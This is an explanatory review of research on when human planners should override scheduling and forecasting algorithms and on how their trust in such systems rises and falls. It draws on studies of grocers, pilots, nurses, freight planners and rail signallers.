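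Safety stock is the extra amount the company keeps in case the forecast is too low. The system sets it at a multiple of the typical size of past forecast errors. If the forecast is 200 units, the typical error is 20, the multiple is 2, and the inventory position is 90 units, safety stock is 40 units and the system recommends ordering 150 (200 + 40 − 90). If panic buying then triples the typical error to 60, safety stock should rise to 120. But the system's error estimate still comes mostly from quiet weeks, so its recommendation rises too slowly. A purchasing manager who sees this has a sensible reason to override it.

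The managers did adjust the recommendations more during the disruption. Wang and colleagues then simulated what would have happened to each product, given its delivery time and shelf life, if the managers had followed the algorithm strictly. Judged by availability, stock levels and waste, the algorithm performed significantly better than the managers' judgement. Algorithms that allowed the size of forecast errors to change over time did better than the grocer's own, so the managers may have been right that the algorithm was lagging but wrong about how to correct it. Drawing partly on interviews, the researchers suggest that users felt the algorithm no longer fitted the situation, but that neither users nor developers had the spare resources to adapt it.

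These results come from one company, and the simulation doesn't count any benefit from managers dealing with things it leaves out. A pandemic is also an unusual disruption because it affects many products at once, whereas a planner with one late delivery can phone the supplier and get a date. Still, the grocer's experience suggests that human judgement doesn't always become more valuable when conditions become less normal.

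Retail managers also depart from recommendations in ordinary times. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers delayed orders that an automatic ordering system recommended and rushed to place orders that it did not. The researchers treat behavioural biases as a possible cause. According to Wang and colleagues, Fildes and Goodwin (2021) found that managers' frequent adjustments to demand forecasts made the forecasts less accurate and added to the managers' workload.

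The best evidence for human adjustment is a large field experiment at a US car parts chain. Kesavan and colleagues (2025) let people adjust the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, and profits rose by 4.92% on average, according to *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*. The gains were largest for products with high margins, products with little sales history, and products from large suppliers. The algorithm has little to learn from when a product has little sales history, so it makes sense that people could help with those products.

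Kesavan and colleagues also found that forecast accuracy alone was a poor guide to how well the algorithm performed. Suppose a shop loses 60 euros of profit on each sale it misses because a part is out of stock, and pays 5 euros to keep each unsold part. The algorithm forecasts 10 sales, a manager changes this to 12, and 11 customers come. Both forecasts are wrong by one unit, but stocking 10 parts would cost the shop 60 euros in lost profit, while stocking 12 would cost it 5 euros for the unsold part. Measuring only accuracy would show no benefit from the manager's change. The same applies when a planner leaves extra time before a job whose delay would stop an assembly line.

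The results at the grocer and the parts chain don't necessarily conflict, because people were adjusting different things. At the parts chain, they adjusted the forecast, and the algorithm still calculated what to stock. The grocer's managers changed the safety margin during a crisis, and to set it well they would have had to estimate how wrong future forecasts would be. The products, countries and research methods also differed, so the comparison can't prove that the type of adjustment explains the different results, and neither company was scheduling machines.

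### Splitting the difference

People often do know something the algorithm doesn't, yet their overrides frequently make the result worse. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) offer an explanation in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, which *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* also summarises. They propose that people take a weighted average of the algorithm's answer and their own:

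final = w × algorithm + (1 − w) × own judgement

Here w is the weight a person gives the algorithm, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (following it completely). The mistake is keeping w the same whether or not the person has useful information that the algorithm lacks. The researchers call this naive advice weighting.

If the algorithm predicts demand of 100 units, the person estimates 140, and w is 0.5, the final answer is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 140 = 120. The estimate of 140 is right if it comes from a customer's call announcing an extra order. But the person may instead be remembering last year's busy season, which the algorithm has already taken into account, and then 100 is right.

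| Answer | If demand is 140 | If demand is 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm alone (100) | 40 too low | correct |
| Own judgement alone (140) | correct | 40 too high |
| Half of each (120) | 20 too low | 20 too high |

The person relied on the algorithm too much with the phone call, when they should have gone all the way to 140, and too little with the memory. The same habit produced both errors, so training people to change how much they trust the algorithm would reduce one error and increase the other.

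How much accuracy is lost by blending a person's figure with the algorithm's depends on how often the person knows more. Suppose the person's 140 is right in one case out of five, and the algorithm's 100 is right in the other four. Following the algorithm every time gives an average error of 0.2 × 40 = 8 units, while splitting the difference gives 20. Even with a weight of 0.8 on the algorithm, the average error is 12.8. A fixed blend does avoid the largest errors, so if losses rise with the square of the error, the 0.8 blend beats the algorithm alone, with an average squared error of 256 against 320. But a person who could tell when their own figure was right would make no error.

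Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong tested the idea in three experiments in which people predicted demand. People followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't, as the formula predicts. Telling people which inputs the algorithm considered reduced this bias, because they could better judge when their own information was a reason to depart from the algorithm.

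Planners can average two values for a lead time, batch size or start date, but not two sequences, since no schedule lies halfway between B, A, C and A, B, C. If a supplier says that material will be four days late and the planner splits the difference by delaying the job two days, the material will still be missing when the job is due to start. Nobody has shown how common this kind of averaging is in factories.

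The remedy is easier to transfer. In the earlier example of three jobs on one machine, the screen could show that the solver used due dates, processing times and machine availability, but not suppliers' delivery notices. A planner who has heard that the material for job B is late would then know that the schedule doesn't allow for the delay, while one who is only worried that B's due date is close would see that the solver already used that date.

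### When an override is likely to help

An override is most likely to help when the planner can name a specific fact that the system doesn't have and that would change the schedule, such as that the castings arrive on Thursday. A feeling that the sequence is wrong is a reason to look more closely, but it may come from past experience that is already in the data. For instance, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that drivers on a ride-sharing platform were less likely to follow recommendations about where to go when these clashed with their own experience of a location. An algorithm's records from many drivers may be a better guide to that location than any one driver's experience.

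Human judgement is also more useful when the system has little relevant history, as with the slow-selling or new parts in a shop. In a factory, this could apply to a product's first production run or a machine just back from a major repair. The planner may also know little in these cases, but can, for example, ask the people who repaired the machine.

Planners also have good reason to step in when the software's output contradicts itself. In *The Power of Disagreement* (2025), a field experiment on loan applications, people working with an algorithm added much more value when they used its inconsistencies as a sign that a recommendation was flawed. A planner could look for similar inconsistencies in a schedule, such as two identical jobs with very different processing times.

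Where possible, the planner should correct the input and run the solver again. Flicker (2025), in *Managerial Insight and "Optimal" Algorithms*, tested a method that takes managers' forecasts, corrects them for bias, and then calculates how much to order. Across eight experiments, it consistently did better than both the managers' own orders and the algorithms used for comparison. In the three-job example, the planner would enter the delivery time of B's material. The correction would stay in the records, so a manager could later see the reason for the change. If the system has no field for the information, or the solver needs an hour and the shift starts in ten minutes, the planner will have to move the job by hand.

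## What do people do when the proposed schedule is flawed?

Field studies in factories mostly show planners overruling the software. Researchers have also deliberately given people flawed plans to see how they respond, usually outside manufacturing. The professionals in these experiments rejected most of the flawed plans. They had more trouble when the flaw was a matter of judgement, such as a flight path too close to a storm, than when it was a plain mistake, such as sending a patient to an occupied room.

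### Understanding the result or the algorithm

Engineers often suggest that software should build a factory's schedule and leave people to repair it when something changes. In *The role of algorithm and result comprehensibility of automated scheduling on complacency*, Cegarra and Hoc (2008) saw a risk in this because several studies had found that even experts who know a machine's limits may adopt its proposals without questioning them. They examined how a scheduling algorithm's characteristics affected how well people rescheduled, and related this performance to complacency.

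They distinguish two kinds of comprehensibility in automated scheduling. Result comprehensibility means that the schedule looks the way a scheduler would expect, given the conventions of the display. On a Gantt chart, for example, a scheduler may take a gap before a job to mean that the job is waiting for something, so an algorithm that leaves gaps without such a reason would mislead the scheduler. Algorithm comprehensibility means that the scheduler can follow how the software arrived at the schedule, which is hard when a complex algorithm hides important constraints.

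Cegarra and Hoc found that people needed a comprehensible result to achieve good production performance and limit complacency. Making the algorithm comprehensible led to poor performance, because understanding it took so much effort. A plant that wants its planners to catch flaws may therefore do better with schedules that follow familiar conventions than with training in how the algorithm works.

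A schedule that is easy to understand probably helps people most in noticing flaws that look odd. It would probably help less in the earlier three-job example, where the proposed order B, A, C looks right to a scheduler even though B's material will be late.

### A route between two storms

The most detailed evidence on how a bad proposal misleads people comes from flight planning. Like a factory planner, a pilot who changes route has to order steps under several constraints, and conditions may change before the plane gets there. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, describe software as brittle when it can fail in situations its designers did not anticipate. A missing constraint can cause the same kind of failure in a factory. The usual safeguard is to keep a person "in the loop" to apply their own expertise.

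The same three researchers, Layton, Smith and McCoy, had tested this safeguard on 30 airline pilots in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994). Three groups of ten pilots each used a different version of a planning tool. In the first version, pilots drew their own routes on a weather map, and the computer worked out fuel and arrival times. In the second, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within those limits. The third had all of these functions and also suggested a route automatically at the start of each case.

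Every pilot worked through the same four cases, and the researchers designed the third so that the computer's suggestion would be poor. The flight was two minutes out of Cheyenne on its way to San Antonio, and thunderstorms were scattered across its route. Some storms reached 43,000 feet, but the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The computer suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that might grow and merge, although a western route was safer. It treated the forecast as certain, so it counted a route that narrowly missed the predicted storms as clear. Pilots with the second version got the eastern suggestion only if they asked for no turbulence and no rain. If they allowed a little of each, the computer suggested the western route.

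| Choice | Drew their own routes | Could ask for a route | Got a route automatically |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case 1: took the computer's route, which was reasonable | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Case 2: missed the faster route, which the computer suggested | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Case 3: took the computer's eastern route, which was poor | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Case 4: took the computer's general direction, which was reasonable | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

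The third case matters most for over-reliance, but its evidence is weak. A gap as large as the one between one pilot in ten and four in ten would appear about 30% of the time even if the version of the tool made no difference. The first case gives stronger evidence that a suggestion influences people's choices, but in that case it led them to an acceptable route.

The suggestions also prevented mistakes. In the second case, four of the pilots who drew their own routes flew south of a storm into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had never looked at the wind map. In the third case, the route one pilot drew around the entire storm system burned 24% more fuel than the sensible western route.

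### The suggestion as a starting point

People may accept a bad plan because the suggestion anchors their search, so they consider fewer alternatives. The first case fits this explanation well. Four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes worked out a route on each side of the storm, and none of the other 20 did.

The third case is an exception. Nine of the ten pilots who were automatically given the poor route worked out alternatives in a different direction, compared with five of those who drew their own routes and three of those who could ask the computer for one. Several drew a western route but rejected it after seeing that moderate turbulence was forecast for the last third of the flight. They then went back to the computer's route without considering what would happen if the storms beside it moved. One pilot chose the eastern route but said in the debriefing that the western one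 was better.

These pilots did check, but they rejected the alternative because of a single fault and accepted the suggestion by default. A factory planner could do the same with the three jobs. Suppose the planner is uneasy about the proposed order B, A, C and tries A, C, B. The screen shows job B finishing four hours late but doesn't show the fault in the proposal, so the planner returns to the proposal without ever trying A, B, C.

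Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow a label to guide design because it describes the outcome, not how the pilot reached it. One pilot even reached the poor eastern route without any suggestion, by choosing one waypoint at a time and never comparing the two sides of the storm. The researchers conclude that keeping people involved doesn't ensure they explore more or choose well.

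### What the screen leaves out

Drawing a route also changed what the pilots looked at. In the first case, those who drew their own route had to zoom in to pick each waypoint. At one point they could turn towards the destination or stay north for longer, and the close-up showed how near the shorter path came to the forecast storm. Six of the ten chose a more cautious northern route, and some wondered aloud how far the storm might move. Most of the pilots with the other versions viewed the computer's route on a map of the whole country and decided it looked fine.

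The researchers had made the same oversight. They had predicted that automatic suggestions might make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but only noticed that this applied to their own first case when they saw the results.

A Gantt chart has a similar gap. The bar for job B shows when B will start, but not whether anyone has confirmed its material. A planner who places B by hand has to think about the delivery to decide when B can start, while a planner who receives a finished chart doesn't. The flight experiment can't separate this explanation from anchoring, because the pilots who drew their own routes saw more detail and also had no suggestion.

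Avril's doctoral thesis, *Automatisation de l'information et fiabilité* (2020), describes an experiment closer to factory work, with six road-freight planners at two French haulage companies. The planners saw delivery routes on paper, presented as the output of a decision support system. Each route the company actually used was shown beside a copy with false figures for distances, loading times or other details. The planners scored both versions from 1 to 5.

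The six planners scored the sound route higher in 21 of 30 comparisons, gave equal scores in eight, and preferred the altered route once. One planner objected that the distance from the warehouse to Versailles should be 22 kilometres, not 13. The number of false details didn't predict whether planners would notice. All six preferred the sound route in one pair where only the distances were false, but five gave equal scores in another pair where the distances, loading times and unloading times were all false.

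Avril then added three cost scores to each route, for health and safety, the economy and the environment. This time the altered copy showed exactly the same route with costs that were 20% to 60% too low. At one of the companies, three planners rated pairs of both kinds:

| What was false | Sound version scored higher | Equal scores | Altered version scored higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distances, times and similar details | 9 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
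| Cost scores | 7 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

Preferring the cheaper of two identical routes makes sense if the costs are right. However, a planner who knows the road to Versailles can spot a false distance but has little to check a health and safety cost against. Still, all three planners scored the sound version higher when the costs were 60% too low, so they could notice a large enough error.

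This result is only suggestive because it comes from three planners. They also saw the correct version next to the false one, which helped them and wouldn't happen at work. But factory software often reduces a schedule to a few totals, such as lateness or machine use. If a constraint is missing, those totals are wrong, and nobody can tell from the totals alone.

### The time a full check takes

A computer can usually check a schedule much more easily than it can make one, because it can test a finished schedule against known constraints in one pass through the jobs. People build a schedule by placing one job at a time and asking whether the material, the machine and the operator will be ready for it. They have to ask the same questions again to check thoroughly for missing constraints, so a thorough check is not much easier for them than making the schedule.

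If a schedule has 60 jobs and the planner needs ten seconds to confirm each of five facts about a job, a full check takes 50 minutes. The chemical planners whom Larco and colleagues observed rescheduled nearly eight times a day. Eight full checks would take six hours and 40 minutes, but those planners spent a little over two hours of an eight-hour shift on all their scheduling decisions. A planner can save time by checking only the jobs that have moved, but a solver that rebuilds the schedule from scratch may move most jobs.

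Cegarra and Hoc's result partly supports this explanation, since the effort of understanding the algorithm hurt performance. However, they studied the effort of following the software's method, and a planner can check a schedule without knowing how the solver produced it. None of the experiments described here timed people both building a schedule and checking one.

Professionals seem to do well when checking a suggestion takes little effort. In *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care* (Gombolay, Yang and colleagues, 2018), 24 doctors and nurses ran a simulated maternity ward. Each played the resource nurse, who assigns a nurse and a room to each patient. Over four ten-minute runs, a small humanoid robot or a computer suggested one assignment at a time, and the participant accepted or rejected it. Within each run, the suggestions were either all good or all bad, and nobody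 told the participants which.

The suggestions came from an algorithm that had learned from more than 3,000 decisions by seven other resource nurses. The researchers produced bad advice by picking the option the algorithm ranked lowest. Some of these suggestions were impossible, such as moving a patient to an occupied room. Others were possible but poor, such as sending a patient to triage after an operation.

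Participants accepted 47 of 418 bad suggestions (11%) and rejected 47 of 411 good ones (11%). They accepted 13% of the robot's bad suggestions and 10% of the computer's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On average they answered about two seconds after the suggestion ended.

This is good evidence against the idea that professionals accept whatever a scheduling system proposes. It is less reassuring about whole schedules, because the participants judged one assignment at a time, the researchers had chosen the worst available option, and the simulation contained the facts needed to reject it. A planner looking for late material has to search dozens of jobs, and the flaw may not appear on the screen.

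### Does a tidy schedule look like a good one?

People may also over-rely on a schedule because a neat chart makes them think someone has thought of everything. This explanation is plausible but has the least support, because none of these experiments varied how tidy a plan looked while keeping its quality the same.

The closest evidence is mixed. In *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* (2024), 90 people solved traffic route problems with AI recommendations, and those whose system gave reasons behaved more complacently. This suggests that a more convincing presentation can discourage checking, although giving reasons is different from tidying the layout. Cegarra and Hoc, however, found that people were less complacent when a schedule looked the way they expected.

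Both effects could be real. A familiar layout makes it easier to notice a job in a strange place, so it should help when a flaw changes how the schedule looks. But it may only reassure planners when the flaw doesn't show, as with late material. An experiment could test this by planting both kinds of flaw in tidy and untidy versions of the same schedule.

### When flaws are rare

Accepting a proposal unchecked can be reasonable if flaws are rare, under the earlier rule for when to check. Flaws were far more common in these experiments than they would be in a usable scheduling system. One of the four automatic route suggestions was poor, and so was half of the hospital advice.

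The pilots' results also show how a system can mislead people and still be worth having. Compared with drawing their own routes, automatic suggestions saved 40% of pilots from the slow route in the second case and led an extra 30% to the dangerous one in the third. Suppose a fraction p of all flights is like the third case and the rest are like the second. The suggestions then do more harm than good only if

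cost of the dangerous route ÷ cost of the slow route > 0.4 × (1 − p) ÷ (0.3 × p).

If a quarter of flights are like the third case, the suggestions do more harm than good once taking the dangerous route is more than 4 times as bad as taking the slow one. If only one flight in a hundred is like that, the dangerous route has to be more than 132 times as bad. Flying into a severe thunderstorm could easily be that much worse than arriving eight minutes late. In a factory, the comparison might be between a stopped assembly line and an extra set-up, and the answer would depend on the plant. The percentages come from ten pilots per group, so the thresholds are only a rough illustration.

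The rarity of flawed proposals excuses people only when they skip a check to save time. It doesn't excuse the pilots who drew a western route and then returned to the eastern one, because they had already spent the time. It also doesn't excuse sending a patient to an occupied room when a glance would show that the room is full.

The hospital study also gives some indication of whether people check less after a system has done well. Gombolay and colleagues report that participants accepted 17.6% of the computer's bad suggestions just after two runs of good advice. They compare this with 6.7% in the second run among those who had started with bad advice. However, the people in the comparison group had already been through one run of bad advice, so they had had more practice at spotting it. Counting the robot's and the computer's suggestions together separates the two influences:

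| When the bad advice came | Accepted in the first bad run | Accepted in the second bad run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 14 of 99 (14%) | 9 of 112 (8%) |
| After two runs of good advice | 16 of 100 (16%) | 8 of 107 (7%) |

Participants were about equally likely to accept bad advice at first whether or not they had seen good advice before, and both groups then improved. With the computer alone the gap was wider, at 10% for those who started with bad advice and 18% for those who had seen good advice, but each figure comes from only about six people. It is clearer that people learned to spot bad advice by seeing a lot of it, which a planner with a mostly reliable system doesn't get to do.

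### From pilots and nurses to factory planners

The pilots, hospital staff and freight planners were all professionals, so being new to the work doesn't explain their mistakes. The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between a pilot's experience and performance in the experiment, so seniority alone may not protect a factory planner from similar mistakes.

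*Allocating functions to human and algorithm in scheduling* points out that research on dividing work between people and machines has concentrated on settings such as nuclear plants and air traffic control, where people decide under time pressure and mistakes endanger lives. Factory planners often have longer to decide, and they may be less alert to danger because a bad schedule usually costs money rather than endangering lives. These differences could make planners more or less likely to over-rely on automated schedules.

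Avril's experiment is the closest to ordinary planning work because the planners dealt with their own companies' customers and roads, but they judged single delivery routes on paper, with no deadline and no deliveries at stake. The missing test would have planners work on their own factory's schedules for several weeks, while researchers occasionally planted a flaw and removed it before production started. Some planners could place the riskiest job by hand before seeing the software's proposal, so that they had to think about that job's material but still received a suggestion. If they caught more flaws than planners who saw only the finished chart, over-reliance would more likely be caused by what the chart leaves out than by the suggestion itself.

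## What makes trust rise, fall or drift away from the system's real quality?

Planners' trust in a scheduling system develops as they use it and see some schedules work and others fail. Most evidence on how this happens comes from laboratory tasks, such as running a simulated dairy. The closest field evidence comes from rail signallers, whose software carries out a timetable, and from demand planners, who adjust sales forecasts.

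### A simulated dairy

Much of the theory of trust in automation rests on experiments that Muir, Lee and Moray ran with a simulated plant for pasteurising milk. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, describes the task and repeats it with Japanese students. A pump moves raw milk from a vat through a heater. A valve lets the milk through if it is between 70 and 85°C, returns it to the vat if cooler, and discards it as burnt if hotter. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible, and can type in a pump speed or let an automatic controller set it.

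In John Lee and Moray's 1992 study, people ran two pumps and a heater, each with its own automatic controller, for 60 trials over three days. According to Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, a pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose a little while the pumps worked well and dropped sharply after each fault.

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, found that any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's output. Distrust of one function of a component also spread to another function of the same component, but not to separate components. If planners react the same way, one who finds a wrong material date in a schedule might start to doubt its processing times as well, but would still trust the separate software that prints the shipping labels.

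In Jieun Lee's repeat, trust depended more on the accuracy of the display than on that of the pump. In some sessions the pump ran 10% faster than requested or varied at random, and in others the display had the same two kinds of error. Among the nine people in the analysis, trust averaged 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with a randomly wrong one. Pump errors had no clear effect on trust, although people pasteurised less milk when the pump always ran too fast. With only nine people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

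### Trust against self-confidence

An operator who distrusts the automatic pump may still use it if they doubt they could do better by hand. Lee and Moray therefore compared trust in the automation, T, with the operator's confidence in running the plant manually, S. In its simplest form, their rule is that people use the automation when T > S and take over when S > T.

Suppose an operator rates trust in a pump's automatic controller at 7 out of 10 and self-confidence in manual control at 6, and so leaves the pump on automatic. A fault cuts trust to 4, and the operator switches to manual. If trust recovers by half a point per trial, it exceeds 6 on the fifth trial. But practice may also raise self-confidence. If self-confidence grows by a quarter of a point per trial, trust takes nine trials to exceed it. Trust may not recover at all if the operator stops watching the automatic controller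 and so never sees that it works again. The same could happen to a planner who goes back to spreadsheets after a bad week and stops looking at the system's proposals.

Real operators don't switch so mechanically. John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, fitted a statistical model to people's ratings and choices over time, with an allowance for each person's general leaning towards automatic or manual control. If b is that leaning, the simple rule becomes

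use the automation when T − S + b > 0.

The operator above would stay on automatic after the fault if b were 3, since 4 − 6 + 3 = 1. The full model accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how people used the three automatic controllers, and it also worked in another experiment with different faults. This fit is close, but may partly come from people repeating what they did on the previous trial.

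Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, explain that the model of trust needed to go back only one trial, because adding earlier trials did not improve its fit to Lee and Moray's data. The previous trial's trust rating already reflected earlier faults, so this result doesn't mean that operators forgot them.

Another experiment contradicts the rule that people rely on automation only when they trust it more than they trust themselves. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019), 80 students judged from the length of a bar whether a product was faulty. They were right roughly 80% of the time alone, then worked with an automated aid that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. Students with the weaker aid rated their trust in it at 2.5 on a 5-point scale,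 while average self-confidence was 3.5, so by the rule they should have ignored it. They followed some of its advice anyway and did slightly worse than they had alone. Across all the students, those with more trust relied more on the aid when it passed a product as sound, but self-confidence did not predict reliance at all.

Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat the aid as a teammate and feel that both should contribute. A planner with this habit would keep part of a poor schedule and change part of a good one. The difference between the tasks may also explain the conflicting results. A pump is either on automatic or not, while the students always saw the aid's answer and could let it influence them slightly. A planner editing a proposed schedule is in much the same position as the students.

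### Rail signallers and the timetable

Automatic Route Setting (ARS) has been used on parts of the British railway for decades. It sets each train's route from the timetable and decides which train goes first when some are late. The signaller watches and can step in by setting a route before ARS does or by switching ARS off for a stretch of track. This is close to scheduling, but ARS acts unless the signaller intervenes, while a factory schedule usually needs a planner's approval first.

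Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 signallers in 24 sessions of 90 minutes and recorded their activity every five seconds. All had used ARS for at least five years. On average, they spent 48% of their time only monitoring and 9% intervening. But the time spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19%, and differed widely even between signallers who handled almost the same trains at the same workstation.

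Balfe and colleagues compared rail signallers who intervened in Automatic Route Setting (ARS) more than others at their workstation with those who intervened less. Those who intervened less trusted ARS more, found it more predictable and were more likely to say that they understood how it works and why it makes its decisions. The two groups did not differ clearly in how competent they thought ARS was. The researchers conclude that understanding may matter more for trust than competence in real safety-critical systems, although laboratory studies usually find that competence and reliability matter most.

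But the signallers all said that ARS performs well in normal running, and strongly disagreed that it performs well during disruption. Because they shared these opinions about its competence, the opinions can't explain why some signallers intervened more than others. The groups were also small, with eight signallers who intervened little and five who intervened a lot. The researchers tested 19 statements against three kinds of activity, and about three of the 57 comparisons would look significant by chance. They found nine significant results, so the overall pattern is probably real, but any single result could be due to chance.

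The study can't show which signallers were right to intervene, because it did not compare delays. Signallers may intervene less because they understand automatic route setting (ARS), or they may feel they understand it because they rarely look closely enough to be surprised. Their overall trust in ARS was neutral, but only one chose to work without it.

Cegarra and Hoc's scheduling experiment seems to suggest the opposite, since making the algorithm comprehensible led to poor performance. This is probably because the signallers had years to learn how ARS behaves, whereas people in an experiment have to work out an algorithm while doing the task.

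### Errors weigh more than successes

Yang and colleagues measured how much a single success or failure changes trust. They had 75 people each complete 40 trials in which they tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier. In each trial, people chose a picture, saw an automated recommendation, chose again, found out whether their final answer was right, and rated their trust from 0 to 100. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, depending on the person's own answers, while a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0 points.

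These figures imply a break-even point. If each success adds g points and each failure removes f points, trust rises on average only if the share of correct recommendations is above

f ÷ (f + g).

If people's own answers were wrong both before and after the advice, their trust rose by an average of 1.6 when the aid was right and fell by an average of 4.2 when it was wrong. At those rates, gains and losses balance when the aid is right 72% of the time (4.2 ÷ 5.8). The final ratings roughly fit this. Before the task, people had scored about 70 on a survey of their general willingness to trust machines. Their trust ended at 57 with an aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 with one that was right 80% of the time, and 82 with one that was right 90% of the time.

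The 72% figure comes from a picture task in which mistakes had almost no consequences. If a bad schedule stops an assembly line and lowers trust by 50 points, while a good one raises it by 1, about 98% of schedules must be good for trust to break even. Trust also tends to level off after repeated use, so the formula shows only whether it rises or falls at first.

The consequences of an error also affected trust. When people's first answer was right and the aid then made a wrong recommendation, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they followed it and by 3.7 if they kept their own answer, although the aid's mistake was the same. Likewise, a planner may forgive a flaw they catch at their desk but lose trust over an identical one that reaches the shop floor. If the flaw does no harm, perhaps because a machine happened to be free, the planner may never hear of it.

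### Trust after the system changes

A scheduling system can get better when the vendor improves the solver or the plant cleans up its data. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, tested whether trust keeps up with changes in reliability. Over 300 trials, people judged which colour was dominant with the help of an automated recommendation. Trust fell as the recommendations went from 100% correct to 50%, but it also fell when they improved from 50% to 100%. In a second experiment, trust grew as the recommendations improved from 70% to 100%.

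Adding up gains and losses of the size Yang and colleagues measured would not produce this result, because a long run of nearly perfect advice should have restored trust. Trust may not have recovered because nobody told people whether their answers were right, which made the improvement hard to see. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, therefore gave 80 people feedback after every trial. Trust still did not follow reliability. People who started with reliable advice trusted it more throughout, even though it was no better than chance by the end.

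People's actions followed the system's quality more closely than their stated trust did. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) had 80 people answer before and after seeing advice, and measured how often they switched to the advice when it contradicted their first answer. Trust stayed flat both in the group whose advice improved and in the group whose advice got worse, but the first group tended to switch more often over time and the second less often. The trends clearly differed between the groups, although neither was statistically clear on its own.

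A plant that surveys its planners after an upgrade could therefore find no change in trust even though they now use the schedules differently. Introducing a weak system early and counting on later updates to win planners over would also be risky. Rittenberg and colleagues advise people to start using automation only when it is reliable enough. However, participants in the 2024 follow-up were judging colours online for four Canadian dollars plus a possible bonus, and a planner who has to answer for late orders may pay more attention to whether the system has improved.

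Demand planners seem to respond when forecasts improve. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was moving from a traditional forecasting model to an AI-based one. People made smaller adjustments as the forecasts got better. Adjustment size is a measure of behaviour, so this result fits the finding that people's use of advice can follow its quality even when their trust ratings don't.

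### The AI label

McKinley and colleagues also found that people reacted more strongly to errors from a system labelled AI than to the same errors from a traditional model. They attribute this to disappointment, because people expect more from AI. The laboratory experiments are better evidence for this than the retailer's data, because the retailer changed the forecasting model and its label at the same time.

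The finding concerns forecasts, which planners adjust up or down, and may not apply to the order of jobs on a machine. If it does apply, a vendor who relabels an old solver as AI makes planners more likely to overreact to a mistake without giving them better schedules.

### High workload

People follow advice more when they are busy. *Algorithm Reliance* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants made recommendations to customers, some with an algorithm's help. Those with an algorithm were more willing to use its advice when customers arrived quickly and when the algorithm was good. But they served customers faster than participants without one only when both conditions held, although everyone would have gained by working faster. The time saved depended partly on how long people spent deciding whether to use the advice. When both conditions held,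 they worked especially quickly in later periods, as they increasingly accepted the advice by default.

A company that buys a scheduling system to save its planners' time could be disappointed even if they accept most of the schedules, because a planner who thinks for twenty minutes before accepting a schedule unchanged may get a better schedule but save little time.

It can be reasonable for planners to accept more of the system's suggestions on a busy day, because checking them takes time from other urgent work. But the planner's workload doesn't make the schedule any better. A busy day in a factory often follows a breakdown or a rush of urgent orders, which is also when the system's records are likely to be out of date. ARS also works badly during disruption, so it helps signallers least when they are busiest.

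### Does experience help?

Studies disagree about how trust changes as people use a system. Muir and Moray found that it changed very little with experience. In Jieun Lee's repeat of their experiment, trust rose from 78 to 82 over four runs with an accurate pump. Both results are little evidence of how much a planner would trust the same software after years of use.

Skill at the task may lower trust. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it led people to correct a wrong answer, but by only 1.2 when they had already been right. Following wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points if their first answer had been right and 4.2 if it had been wrong, though that difference could be due to chance. By the break-even formula, people who already know the answer need advice that is right about 76% to 81% of the time to keep trusting it, while those who don't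 know need only 69% to 72%. An expert planner may therefore trust a system less than a novice does, because a good schedule only confirms what the expert already knew.

Self-confidence may also make trust more accurate. Rittenberg and colleagues found that the system's reliability influenced trust more when people were more self-confident. However, a confident planner isn't necessarily a skilled one, and Layton and colleagues found no apparent link between pilots' experience and how well they handled the computer's routes. Experts also sometimes accept weak advice. Wiczorek and Meyer cite a study of advice between people in which experts accepted about 20% of what novices told them.

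Finding out how their decisions turned out can help people learn more from experience, but it doesn't always. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, feedback after each decision brought students with the 90% aid close to the aid's accuracy. It didn't improve the accuracy of students with the 70% aid, who kept using advice that was worse than their own judgement. Factory planners usually get less feedback than either group because nobody sees how a rejected schedule would have performed.

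### When planners stop building schedules

Over years, planners who rely on scheduling software may lose the knowledge they need to check its schedules. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes away the practice people need in order to step in when it fails. Planners get that practice by building schedules by hand, which teaches them which jobs clash and which set-ups take longer than recorded.

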